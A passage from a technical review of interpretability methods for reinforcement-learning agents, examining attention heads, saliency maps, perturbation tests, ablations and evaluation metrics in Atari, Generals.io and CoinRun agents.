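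This division is plausible because an actor-critic agent's two outputs require different information. But the evidence for it is an overlap between pictures. A blur changes the key and value vectors that all four heads use, so it does not isolate one head's contribution. Blanking one head's output and measuring the change in the agent's two outputs would test the claim more directly.

### The pasted fish and the 10% cutoff

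To test whether the agent uses what its heads attend to, Mott and colleagues made two changes to a running agent. In one, they pasted a fish into the frames of Seaquest. It entered from the left at the start of an episode, which no fish had done in training. The fish existed only in the picture, so the agent's shots could not destroy it. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. When the fish stayed on the screen, the agent turned back and fired again.

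This is stronger evidence that the agent uses the heads' answers than it would be in most networks, because the answers are the only route from the frame to the top memory. The agent's reaction must therefore have depended on them. The test does not show which head carried the information, and Mott and colleagues present one sequence without saying how often the agent reacted this way.

The cutoff test concerns the dark parts of the maps, where small weights can add up across 540 cells. For example, 500 cells with a weight of 0.001 each would make up half of an answer, although they would look black next to a cell with a weight of 0.2. Mott and colleagues set every weight below 10% of its map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and let the agent play 15 times with and without the cutoff.

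| Game | Score with the cutoff, as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They conclude that performance doesn't degrade. The uncertainties are wide enough to hide a loss of 10% or 20%, but the agents clearly don't depend on the dark regions for most of their score. The test is less informative about the diffuse heads that Mott and colleagues also found, because few cells in an even map fall below the cutoff of a tenth of the maximum. It also doesn't show whether the heads do different jobs, since the cutoff would barely change four identical sharp maps.

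### What happens without state-dependent queries

The agent's median score across 57 games is 407.1%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. A deeper network without attention has a median of 284.5%. The agent's results vary a lot between games, though, and on Battle Zone it scored only 2.1%, compared with 151.9% for the network without attention.

To find out how much the queries contribute, Mott and colleagues trained two altered versions of the agent on seven games for 2 billion steps. In one, the queries are learned during training but are the same for every screen. The other has no queries and weights each cell according to the length of its key vector.

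| Game | State-dependent queries | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

Mott and colleagues report medians of 541.1% with state-dependent queries, 274.7% with fixed queries and 274.5% with none. The twofold gap compares scores on different games. The higher median is the full agent's score on Asteroids, and the two lower medians are scores on Enduro, where all three agents tie. The individual games are more informative. State-dependent queries clearly win on five of them, by a factor of about 1.5 to 6. Mott and colleagues count six wins, which must include the tie on Enduro.

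On Seaquest, by contrast, fixed queries scored about 50 times as much as state-dependent ones. Mott and colleagues suggest that the game needs little sequential decision-making because its enemies follow such a regular pattern. That doesn't explain why the version without queries also did badly. The full agent scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the comparison on 57 games but 28.2% here. Mott and colleagues don't discuss this gap, but it suggests that Seaquest scores depend heavily on the training run or its length.

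The five wins suggest that attention is more useful when the agent can change what it looks for with the situation. A head with a fixed query ranks the same patterns in the same order on every screen, much as each map in region-sensitive Rainbow does. But region-sensitive Rainbow might not gain as much from state-dependent queries. It passes on the whole weighted grid, so poorly chosen weights only weaken information that a four-answer bottleneck would lose.

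None of these scores measures specialisation. A head with a fixed query might be easier to name than one whose target changes, even though it belongs to a weaker agent. The ablation also suggests that several maps that can't adapt to the situation may be no better than one. All heads in the original agent share one set of keys, so if the version without queries kept that arrangement, all its heads would have the same map. That version beat the one with four fixed queries on five of the seven games, though only narrowly on Ms. Pac-Man.

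George (2021) rebuilt the agent for a master's thesis, *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*. After 10 million training steps on Pong, it was still losing by about 20 points, while five other attention-based designs were winning by about 20. It also learned more slowly than the others on Enduro. George used one seed and 200 times fewer steps than the ablation did, so these results show slow learning rather than a failure to replicate. A version with a transformer in place of the top memory played well, but George found that its attention maps did not explain the agent's actions well enough.

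### Keys instead of screen regions in a Q-network

Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, describe an attention design that does output Q-values. Its attention is not spread over the screen. An encoder compresses the four latest frames into a single vector h of 256 numbers, and the agent compares this vector with a set of learned keys. Each action has 20 keys, and each key stands for a fixed return between −25 and 25, drawn at random before training. A softmax over the matches between h and the keys gives the weights w, and the Q-value is the weighted average of the returns v:

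$$w^a_i = \frac{\exp(h \cdot h^a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(h \cdot h^a_j)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w^a_i\,v_i$$

If a screen matches the "move right" key for a return of 10 with a weight of 0.8 and the "move right" key for a return of −5 with a weight of 0.2, the Q-value of moving right is 8 − 1 = 7. Each key works like the centre of a cluster of screens on which a certain action should bring a certain return. Researchers can see how much each key contributed because its weight and return aren't combined with those of other keys until the final sum.

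Two parts of the training error favour interpretable keys. A diversity penalty makes different screens in a training batch use different keys, whereas the agent of Mott and colleagues has no term rewarding differences between heads. A reconstruction error requires a decoder to redraw the screen from h. The agent therefore needs no labels, but its features are shaped by these two terms as well as by reward. When Annasamy and Sycara made reconstruction 10 or 100 times as important, the pictures improved but the score on Ms. Pac-Man fell by about 45%.

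Because the keys lie in the same space as h, the decoder can turn a key into a picture. In Ms. Pac-Man, the keys for a return of 25 produce yellow blobs in many places, which differ between actions. Annasamy and Sycara take the blobs to be positions of the player's character that the network has memorised. On this reading, a key responds to the player in particular places where a particular action was rewarded in training, rather than wherever the player appears. In Space Invaders, the pictures show the player's cannon and the aliens in specific combinations of positions.

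Annasamy and Sycara checked the pictures decoded from the keys by choosing actions according to how closely the current screen resembled each one. These choices matched the agent's own in at most 31% of cases. Their baseline of 11%, for random choices among nine actions, is too low because, by their count, three actions make up nearly 65% of what the agent does. Always guessing the most common action would therefore be right at least 21% of the time, so the pictures explain only a small part of the agent's choices. They suggest that one reason may be that the decoder was not trained on keys.

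The researchers got clearer results by changing the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, they placed an extra pellet next to a route that the agent had followed in training. The agent kept to its route with high confidence and left the pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation by shooting from the left. When they turned the formation upside down, the agent shot from the left again and failed to clear the ships. They conclude that the features are shallow and that the agent doesn't model how objects interact.

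Leaving one pellet could also be a sensible choice, and these are a few hand-made cases with no failure rate. But they are consistent with another test, in which Annasamy and Sycara merged several training screens into one impossible screen that showed the player in several places. The agent gave strong weights to the keys for all the corresponding actions, and each action's saliency map highlighted nearly the same region as on the original screen. The keys seem to respond independently to separate regions of the board.

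### Self-attention: mixtures where researchers expected single objects

In self-attention, the queries come from the input itself. Each position compares its query with the keys of all positions and receives a weighted average of their vectors. Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, inserted such a layer after the first convolution of an Atari network and trained it with PPO. They tested six variants, averaging scores over three seeds. The basic variant beat the plain network on five of ten games, though two of the gains were below 2%. The variant that had two attention layers and passed on only their output scored far below the plain network on several games, including Demon Attack, where it got 5,510 points against 222,650.

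Pictures made from the gradients of the chosen action show the agent following several enemies at once, and in Ms. Pac-Man even the spot where a blinking enemy was last visible. The pictures aren't made from the attention weights, so they don't show what any attention map selected. The blinking enemy is also still visible in the earlier frames of the input stack. Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, argue that a network without attention could learn to track such an enemy as well.

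Bramlage and Cortese also used PPO, but gave their agents labelled quantities, such as the ball's horizontal position, instead of pixels. Their experiments therefore don't test whether a network can find objects, but the labels make the heads easy to interpret. Across seven Atari games, no head specialised in a single quantity. One head in Pong combined the ball's horizontal position with the opponent's vertical position, and the agent in Seaquest periodically combined the player's depth with the oxygen level.

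In the follow-up study, *Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning*, Bramlage and Cortese (2021) compared this agent with a version whose heads could select quantities but not mix them. Over ten training runs on each of three games, the version without mixing improved a little on Pong but did not become competitive on any game. The comparison is slightly biased against selection because this version also lacked the final layer that could have combined the selected quantities later. Still, the heads that worked well detected relations more than objects. Some combined the ball's position at two moments, which gives its speed, and others combined the horizontal positions of the ball and the player.

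One of their experiments also limits what the ablation by Mott and colleagues can show. They trained a version whose attention depended only on the names of the quantities, so its maps stayed almost constant during play. It scored nearly as well as the full agent, while a version whose attention depended only on the current numbers did much worse. Fixed attention lowers the score only slightly here because the ball's position is always in the same input slot. On a screen the ball moves, so a head has to locate it again in every frame. The benefit of state-dependent queries therefore probably depends on how far the input format already fixes where each quantity appears.

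### One readable head out of 56

The agents so far are small by current standards. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, examined the heads of a much stronger player. In Generals.io, two players expand their armies across a grid and win by capturing the opponent's general. Each player sees only the cells near their own territory, so they have to find the enemy general first. The agent is a transformer trained with PPO, and its reward depends only on whether it wins or loses. It has seven layers of eight heads, each with its own attention map over 64 patches of the board. In a transformer layer, the heads' outputs stay separate until a further layer mixes them, so blending two heads changes what that layer receives.

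Straka and colleagues found that most individual heads do not follow things a human player would recognise. They describe the representations as largely distributed and report that many heads seem to change function when the game enters a new phase, for example at the first contact with the enemy. Keeping the heads' outputs separate does not prevent such changes, and the agent beat the two strongest human players without needing a stable, nameable role for each of its 56 heads. These are general impressions, however, and Straka and colleagues do not say how many heads changed function or how they judged this.

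Unlike the other heads, head 4 of layer 5 (counting from zero) appeared to follow the likely position of the enemy general. At the start of a game, its attention forms a broad band at some distance from the agent's own base, consistent with the rule that the two generals start at least 17 steps apart. The attention narrows as the game goes on. Straka and colleagues tested this impression on 2,048 self-play games (1.5 million turns) by comparing the peak of the head's attention with the general's true position.

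| Phase of the game | Peak on the general's patch | Peak within one patch | Mean distance in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact with the enemy | 3% | 23% | 3.1 |
| After contact, general still hidden | 32% | 79% | 1.1 |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% | 0.1 |

A random guess would hit the right patch 1.6% of the time and come within one patch 12% of the time. The 94% is the least surprising figure, because the agent's input records the general's position once the agent has seen it. The 32% is more interesting, because the general is still hidden and the network has to infer where it is. Accuracy in this phase also rises with time since contact.

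A random guess is a weak baseline for this phase, though. The place where the two armies meet gives some evidence of where the enemy started, and a simple rule based on it would also beat 1.6%. Without comparing the head to such a rule, it is hard to tell how much inference the head adds. Straka and colleagues also singled out this head, which ranks first of the 56 by average attention to the general's patch, so it is weak evidence about a typical head.

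Even so, this identifies the head's function much more convincingly than a set of chosen frames would. It covers every turn of the games, uses the general's true position as a label that the agent never received while the general was hidden, and separates the phases in which the head might behave differently. Straka and colleagues state that it doesn't establish the head's causal role in the policy. They measured the attention of the network's value token, which presumably feeds the estimate of who will win, so the head could improve that estimate without changing any moves.

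## Identifying what an attention map responds to

Straka and colleagues identified what their one readable head follows by comparing it with the enemy general's true position. Most names for attention maps have weaker support. The name "player tracker", for example, is based on a researcher seeing bright patches over the player's car. To name a map this way, the researcher has to find the pixels it responds to and then decide what those pixels show.

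### How much of the screen one cell covers

An attention map in region-sensitive Rainbow has 7 × 7 weights, and the input has 84 × 84 pixels. The simplest way to display the map is to enlarge it twelvefold and lay it over the screen, so that each weight colours a square of 12 × 12 pixels. This is misleading because the score used to compute each weight depends on a receptive field much larger than the square.

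After the third convolution, each receptive field covers 36 × 36 = 1,296 pixels, which is 18% of the screen and nine times the area of the coloured square. Neighbouring fields are only 8 pixels apart, because the steps of the three convolutions multiply to 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. On the original 160 × 210 screen, each field corresponds to a patch of about 69 × 90 pixels.

The square is also off-centre in most fields. With the map's columns numbered from 0 to 6, the field of column m covers pixels 8m to 8m + 35, but its square covers pixels 12m to 12m + 11. (Yang and colleagues add a one-pixel border to the input, which shifts every field by one pixel.) Only the middle column's square is centred in its field. The leftmost square ends at pixel 11, but an object at pixel 30 can light it up.

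*Pay Attention to What and Where?* gives a general formula for this displacement. For fields of width L that lie S pixels apart, on a screen W pixels wide with N cells across, it amounts to

$$D = (mS + l) - \left(m + \frac{l}{L}\right)\frac{W}{N}$$

where l is the object's position within the field. The first bracket is where the object is, and the rest is where the enlarged map puts it. For this encoder, D = 2l/3 − 4m. An object at the centre of its field (l = 18) is therefore displaced by 12 pixels in the leftmost column, by nothing in the middle one and by 12 pixels the other way in the rightmost. Enlarging the map pushes everything outwards from the centre of the screen.

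Neighbouring fields also overlap by 28 of their 36 pixels, so a pixel at the centre of the screen lies in the fields of 25 of the 49 cells. A ball there could light up one or more of those 25 squares, and the enlarged map would not show that they all respond to the same ball.

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* avoids the displacement by drawing the whole receptive field of every cell, with brightness set by the cell's weight, and adding the brightness where fields overlap. This highlights pixels that could have mattered, but the result is coarse. It also makes the middle of the screen too bright. Unless the researcher corrects for the overlaps, a map with equal weights everywhere would appear 25 times as bright at the centre as in a corner.

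### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Yang and colleagues tried the enlarged overlay and rejected it because it located objects so badly. Yang and colleagues instead take the highest score in each map and calculate how much it would change for a tiny change in each pixel of the input S:

$$G_n = \frac{\partial \max_l A_{n,l}}{\partial S}$$

A_{n,l} is the score that map n gives to cell l before the softmax or sigmoid. One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, whose absolute value is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A soft mask multiplies each pixel of the frame by its rescaled value. A binary mask keeps the pixels whose rescaled value is above a threshold and blacks out the rest.

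The gradient can separate a sprite from the empty road next to it, even when both lie in the same field. But it describes only the winning cell. Every pixel outside that cell's field has a gradient of exactly zero, so the picture never covers more than 18% of the screen, and a second cell with almost the same score contributes nothing to it. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a pixel would raise or lower the score, so the cell might score highly despite a highlighted enemy rather than because of it.

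Yang and colleagues write that soft and binary masks do not differ in principle, and they chose binary ones because the soft masks looked fuzzy and uneven. The unevenness may be informative, though, because what a binary mask shows depends on its threshold, which Yang and colleagues do not state. Suppose that the rescaled gradient is 1.0 on the player's car, 0.45 on a rival car and 0.3 on the edge of the road. With a threshold of 0.5, the mask covers only the player's car, so the network appears to have a player detector. At 0.4, the mask for the same network covers both cars and suggests a car detector. At 0.25, it also covers the edge of the road and suggests a detector with no obvious name.

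Because rescaling sets the largest gradient in each frame to 1, it also makes a frame in which no pixel has much effect on the score look as decisive as one in which the player's car has a large effect. A researcher could avoid both problems by fixing the threshold in advance, in the gradient's original units, and reporting how the map changes at higher and lower thresholds.

### Blurring the screen one spot at a time

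A gradient describes tiny changes in brightness, which may say little about what would happen if an object were missing. The blurring method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* makes larger changes. For a spot around pixel (i, j), it computes a blurred frame I′ and a saliency score S:

$$I'_{ij} = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + \bar{I} \odot M_{ij}, \qquad S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

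I is the frame and Ī is a blurred copy of it. The mask M is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, so it is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades out over several pixels. π is the list of the network's action scores before it turns them into probabilities. The blur smears out a ball instead of deleting it, so the network loses the ball's exact position. A grey square would remove more, but it would also add edges that were never in the game.

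The method takes a lot of computation because it runs the network again for every blurred copy of a frame. It uses frames of 80 × 80 pixels and tests every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 blurred copies per frame. With the original, that is 257 runs per frame, or 514,000 for an episode of 2,000 frames. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed a version that blurs circles and spaces them by their radius. With a radius of 3 pixels, one saliency map took 2.6 seconds on their graphics card, or about 44 minutes for 1,000 frames. With a radius of 1 pixel, one map took nearly 23 seconds.

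A researcher who wants to know what an attention map responds to can replace the policy in the formula with the map's own scores:

$$S_n(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_l \left( A_{n,l}(I) - A_{n,l}(I'_{ij}) \right)^2$$

The sum covers all 49 cells, so this version also includes changes in the cells with the next-highest scores, which the gradient of the highest score leaves out. Testing several maps takes no more runs of the network than testing one, because each run produces the scores for all of them. Recording the signed change in a single cell's score, instead of squaring it, shows whether the blur lowered that score, as it should if the cell responds to the blurred object.

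When the map uses a softmax, the scores are better to measure than the weights. Suppose the player's cell and an enemy's cell both have a score of 3, their receptive fields do not overlap, and all other scores are negligible. Each cell gets a weight of 0.5. If blurring the enemy lowers its score to 0, the weight of the player's cell rises to 0.95, although nothing in its receptive field has changed. Someone measuring only the weights would see this rise, and the player's cell would seem to respond to the enemy.

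A dark region in a perturbation picture is also easy to overinterpret. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, a strong Pong agent's policy depended almost entirely on its own paddle as the ball approached, and hardly at all on the ball. The paper attributes this to the game's determinism, but the method blurs only the current frame, and the agent's memory may already have held the ball's path. A DQN presents a similar difficulty because its input contains four frames, so blurring the ball in the latest one leaves three sharp copies.

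The kind of perturbation matters too. Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps of DQN agents by starting from a fully obscured screen and uncovering the most salient pixels first, 84 at a time. If the map is right, the agent's original output should return quickly. On Ms. Pac-Man, a method that makes its maps by covering patches in black scored 3.08 when the obscured screen was black, compared with 0.53 for uncovering pixels in random order. When the obscured screen was random noise, it scored 0.54 and random order scored 0.85. Which pixels matter apparently depends on whether black or noise replaces them. No method did well in every version of the test, so an identification that holds under only one kind of perturbation is weak.

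### An encoder in which every square is in the right place

These methods are all meant to recover a location that the encoder has blurred. The Interpretable Feature Extractor, from Pham and Cangelosi's *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, prevents the blurring instead. In its first stage, each convolution moves by the full width of its filter, so the fields never overlap. With S = L, the displacement formula gives zero everywhere. Each attention score then depends only on its cell's vector, as in region-sensitive Rainbow, so enlarging the map puts each weight over exactly the pixels that produced its score.

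The second stage is an ordinary network with overlapping filters that receives the weighted grid. The agent includes this stage because non-overlapping filters may learn less well, since an object that straddles two patches produces different responses than it would inside one patch. The overlap does not affect the placement of the map, because the network computes the map before the second stage.

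Pham and Cangelosi trained their Rainbow agent for 50 million frames on each of the 57 games, and did the same with a version that has only the first stage. The reduced version scored 896% and 134% of human level on the two summary measures, lower than both the full design and the agent without attention. (Their table labels the larger figure in each pair as the median and the smaller as the mean, but the labels are probably swapped, because a few games with very high scores usually pull the mean far above the median.) Avoiding overlap altogether therefore seems to lower scores slightly, and the second stage makes up for it. On six games, the full design also scored slightly higher than the agent of Mott and colleagues, at 1,550% and 1,970% against 1,513% and 1,797%.

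These figures measure how well the agents play. Pham and Cangelosi support the accuracy of the maps only with overlays on consecutive frames. Their maps highlight the ball in Pong and the cars in Enduro, while maps from an overlapping encoder drift and show several spots for one object. The formula predicts errors of this kind, so the comparison is believable, but the overlays don't show how large the improvement is.

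Pham and Cangelosi's comparison with the four-headed agent of Mott and colleagues is harder to interpret. In Space Invaders, one of that agent's heads shows bright spots above and to the left of the enemies, and another shows them below and to the left. Pham and Cangelosi attribute these offsets to displacement. However, the tripwires that Mott and colleagues found in this game are also bright spots with no object under them. An overlay therefore can't show whether a spot next to an object is a display error or a place that the agent uses.

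Small receptive fields don't guarantee a readable map. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* reports an agent whose attention module comes directly after the first convolution, where each field is only 8 pixels wide. It played about as well as the version with the module after the third convolution, but its maps were less coherent. Another design, with small fields in its final layer, gave much crisper maps but scored lower, with 866 against 6,634 on Beam Rider and 2,114 against 5,094 on Enduro. Some of that loss probably comes from summing all the cells into one vector, which this design also does, because the same step lowered scores in the ordinary encoder.

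### Object labels from the emulator

Once the highlighted pixels are known, a researcher still has to identify what they show. Doing this by eye for a whole game is slow, and the researcher may count a patch near the player as a patch on the player. For Atari games, the researcher can instead use the emulator to read the console's 128 bytes of memory, which store values such as sprite positions and the state of the clock. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) introduced the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, which identifies the meaning of these bytes in 22 games and outputs a label for every frame.

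*OCAtari* (2023) converts the game's memory, including bytes that encode positions, into a list of the objects on the screen, each with a category. It can also find the objects in the picture with simple computer vision, which provides a check on the memory readings. One option leaves out displays such as the score, but it should stay off when studying attention maps because attention can fall on these displays, as when the second map of region-sensitive Rainbow moved to the board that counts down the remaining cars.

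A researcher can check an unsupervised detector by making boxes from object positions and passing them only to the program that scores the attention maps, after training has ended. In *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues instead use such boxes to black out everything else in the agent's input, which shows the agent where the objects are.

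The boxes have to match the agent's input. Shrinking the screen to 84 × 84 multiplies horizontal positions by 0.525 and vertical ones by 0.4, so a car in columns 76 to 92 and rows 150 to 165 ends up in columns 40 to 48 and rows 60 to 66. A moving car also occupies up to four places in the stack of frames. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* addressed the same problem in recordings of human gaze by pooling the gaze points from all the original images behind each stack. Pooling boxes this way avoids penalizing a map for responding to movement, but it makes the target larger and easier to hit.

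The labels cover only what someone thought to list. Places like the dawn mountains and empty fields in Enduro, or the empty points in Space Invaders, are not objects in the usual sense. Without a category for everything else, a map that responds to these places would seem to respond to nothing or to the nearest object.

### Hit rate, precision and recall

Let M_t be the set of pixels that a map highlights in frame t, and O_t the set of pixels inside the boxes of one class of object, such as the player's car. Three numbers describe how well they match:

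$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{frames in which } M_t \text{ and } O_t \text{ overlap}}{\text{frames that contain the class}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_t |M_t \cap O_t|}{\sum_t |M_t|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_t |M_t \cap O_t|}{\sum_t |O_t|}$$

Precision is the share of the highlighted area that belongs to the object, and recall is the share of the object that the map highlights. The hit rate is closest to what people judge when they look at pictures. A stricter version counts only frames in which the map's peak lies on the object. Straka and colleagues made this stricter kind of comparison with the general's position.

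A high hit rate can mislead. In an invented example, a researcher scores a map on 1,000 frames of a racing game. The map highlights 400 pixels per frame, all in the lower middle of the screen.

| What the pixels show | Pixels in all frames | Highlighted | Hit rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's car | 50,000 | 40,000 | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Other cars | 100,000 | 80,000 | 90% | 80% | 20% |
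| Bare road around them | 350,000 | 280,000 | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The map responds to a part of the screen, regardless of what is there. It highlights the player's car in 90% of frames because the car is usually in that part, but it also highlights 80% of the other cars and 80% of the bare road. A set of pictures taken only from the frames where it highlights the player's car would look like good evidence for a player detector, because it would leave out the other cases.

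Low precision alone would not rule out a player detector. If a real one highlighted its whole field of 1,296 pixels around a car of 50 pixels, its precision could not exceed 50/1,296, or about 4%. Comparing recall between classes is more informative, because a coarse player detector would highlight other cars and stretches of road only when they were close to the player. Its recall for them would therefore be much lower than for the player's car.

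Another check pairs the map from each frame with the object boxes from a different frame, chosen at random. If the hit rate on the player's car in the example only falls from 90% to 88%, following the car accounts for just two percentage points. The hit rate of a map that follows the car should fall far more, provided the car moves around enough. In Space Invaders, where the player's cannon stays at the bottom of the screen, the shuffled frames must come from moments when the cannon was far to one side or the other.

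All three numbers depend on the threshold. Lowering it highlights more pixels, which never reduces the hit rate or recall, and a mask that covers the whole screen scores 100% on both. Hit rate and recall are therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports precision and gives results for several thresholds.

### Comparing the picture with one from an untrained network

A saliency map can also highlight objects for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Many Atari sprites are small shapes on a plain background, so a method that only detects edges would find them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this in image classifiers. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The second compared a normally trained network's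 maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could memorise but not generalise from.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that visual inspection is a poor way to tell whether an explanation depends on the model.

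These results favour the plain gradient that Yang and colleagues used, though nobody had tested it on the scores of an attention module. Huber and colleagues ran the random-weights test on perturbation methods, using 1,000 screens from each of four Atari games, and most methods passed. However, maps from the blurring method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* depended surprisingly little on the output layer, which affects the action most directly. Replacing the blur with black circles barely helped, but measuring the change in only the chosen action's score, instead of in all the actions' scores, made the maps far more dependent on that layer. This suggests that researchers studying an attention map should also measure a specific score instead of a general disturbance in the network.

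*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. An Atari screen usually contains several objects, so guided backpropagation might do better there than the 2018 results imply.

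Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem by comparing saliency maps across conditions instead of interpreting single maps. They measure how much saliency falls on each labelled object, mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation (a method that distributes an output's score backward through the network's layers). They test agents on the same set of screens throughout training, so the objects' sizes, colours and edges stay constant and any change in the measurements must come from the network's weights. They also repeat their main results with gradient and perturbation methods.

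Suppose a large, bright sprite receives 30% of the saliency in an untrained network and 55% after training. The method's bias towards bright sprites may explain the 30%, but it can't easily explain the increase. Comparing with an untrained network therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the bias could grow or shrink as the network changes. The comparison also can't test selectivity, because that requires some screens without the object, and Beylier and colleagues use only screens on which all the chosen objects are present and none overlap.

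The natural baseline for a trained agent's attention map is a map from the same architecture with its initial random weights. The untrained network's maps will not be uniform, because a cell that contains a sprite differs from the many background cells, and even random filters may score it unusually high. If the untrained map highlights the player in 60% of frames and the trained one in 90%, training accounts for at most the 30-point difference. This baseline would also help interpret a test in which Pham and Cangelosi trained an agent on either Krull or Hero and ran it on the other game. The attention map still highlighted objects, which they took as a sign that the extractor had transferred some of its knowledge. They did not report results for an untrained extractor, which might have highlighted some of the same objects.

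## Detectors in agents that have no attention module

Agents with an attention module also have ordinary layers, which learn from the same reward as the layers of a plain DQN. If detectors form in the ordinary layers of agents without the module, attention isn't necessary for detectors to form.

### Clusters of screens in a DQN

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) let DQNs play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer on 120,000 screens. They plotted each screen as a point on a plane using t-SNE, which places screens with similar activations close together. They coloured the points by properties of the game, such as the ball's position.

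In Seaquest, the points separated mainly by the oxygen left and whether the submarine carried a diver. In Breakout, they separated by the ball's position and direction and by whether the agent had dug a tunnel through the bricks. One Breakout cluster contained screens on which a bug in the emulator lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent gave these screens high values, as it did screens with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics and not only its pixels.

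A cluster is a set of screens, though, and a detector is a unit. Clear clusters can form even if no neuron detects anything that a person would name. Here is an invented example with two neurons:

| Screen | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, no diver | 0 | 1 |
| Low oxygen, diver | 1 | 0 |
| High oxygen, no diver | 1 | 2 |
| High oxygen, diver | 2 | 1 |

Each of the four kinds of screen produces a different pair of activations, so a plot would show four separate clusters. But each neuron outputs 1 for two kinds of screen that differ in both oxygen and divers, so neither neuron detects oxygen or divers.

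Clusters can also come from the input. Screens with a full oxygen gauge look alike, and an untrained network might group some of them together too. The emulator bug is evidence against this explanation, but only for one cluster.

### A channel that follows the submarine

In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) looked at single units. They collected agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 games, all with the standard three convolutional layers. Their patch finder runs an agent, finds the screens on which a chosen channel responds most strongly, and cuts out the receptive field of the cell with the highest activation.

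One agent learned Seaquest with Ape-X, a DQN variant that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. A channel in the agent's third layer followed the submarine. Such and colleagues noticed this in a video of the network's activations, then used the patch finder to confirm that the channel responded most strongly to submarines.

The patches alone would be weak evidence. About half of the receptive fields cover the centre of the screen, so a randomly chosen patch would often include a submarine. The video is better evidence because the bright spot moves with the submarine. However, Seaquest also has enemy submarines, and the paper doesn't report whether they activate the channel or how often the channel fails to respond to the player's submarine.

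Such and colleagues found no unit of this kind in agents trained by two evolutionary algorithms, which try random changes to the weights instead of passing corrections back through the layers. Activations in those agents seemed more spread out. The training method may not be the cause, because every evolutionary agent they show in Seaquest dives to the bottom and shoots until its oxygen runs out, so it has little need to track the submarine's depth.

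Rainbow agents without attention had readable filters even in the first layer. One filter in Seaquest always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen. Something fixed in the picture, such as the screen's edge, must cause this, because the same filter is applied everywhere. Such and colleagues suggest that later layers could use it as a reference point for locating objects. Another filter responded to blinking rather than to a particular object. Both the oxygen gauge and the submarine blink when oxygen is low.

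The team also created synthetic inputs by starting from random noise and adjusting all four frames to raise one unit's activation. For one third-layer channel in Rainbow, the synthetic image contained blinking objects, and the patch finder showed that the channel responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to explode. For another channel, the synthetic image was hard to interpret, but the patches showed the submarine nearing the surface. Synthetic images can help identify what a unit detects, but they often aren't enough on their own.

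### Coins and buzzsaws in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analyses an actor-critic agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to avoid enemies and buzzsaws and reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates levels at random, and the coin is the only source of reward. The agent sees one colour frame of 64 × 64 pixels at a time, with its speed painted into the top left corner. It fails about one level in 200.

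The most readable features were in the third of the agent's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. To find them, Hilton and colleagues first calculated how much each activation in this layer contributed to the value estimate:

$$\text{attribution} = A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\,d\alpha$$

A is the layer's grid of activations, and F is the part of the network that turns these activations into a value estimate. The integral scales all the activations up from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's effect on the value estimate. The attributions sum to F(A) − F(0). For example, if the value estimate is 0.9 and would be 0.6 with every activation at zero, the attributions sum to 0.3. A coin might contribute 0.4 and a buzzsaw −0.1.

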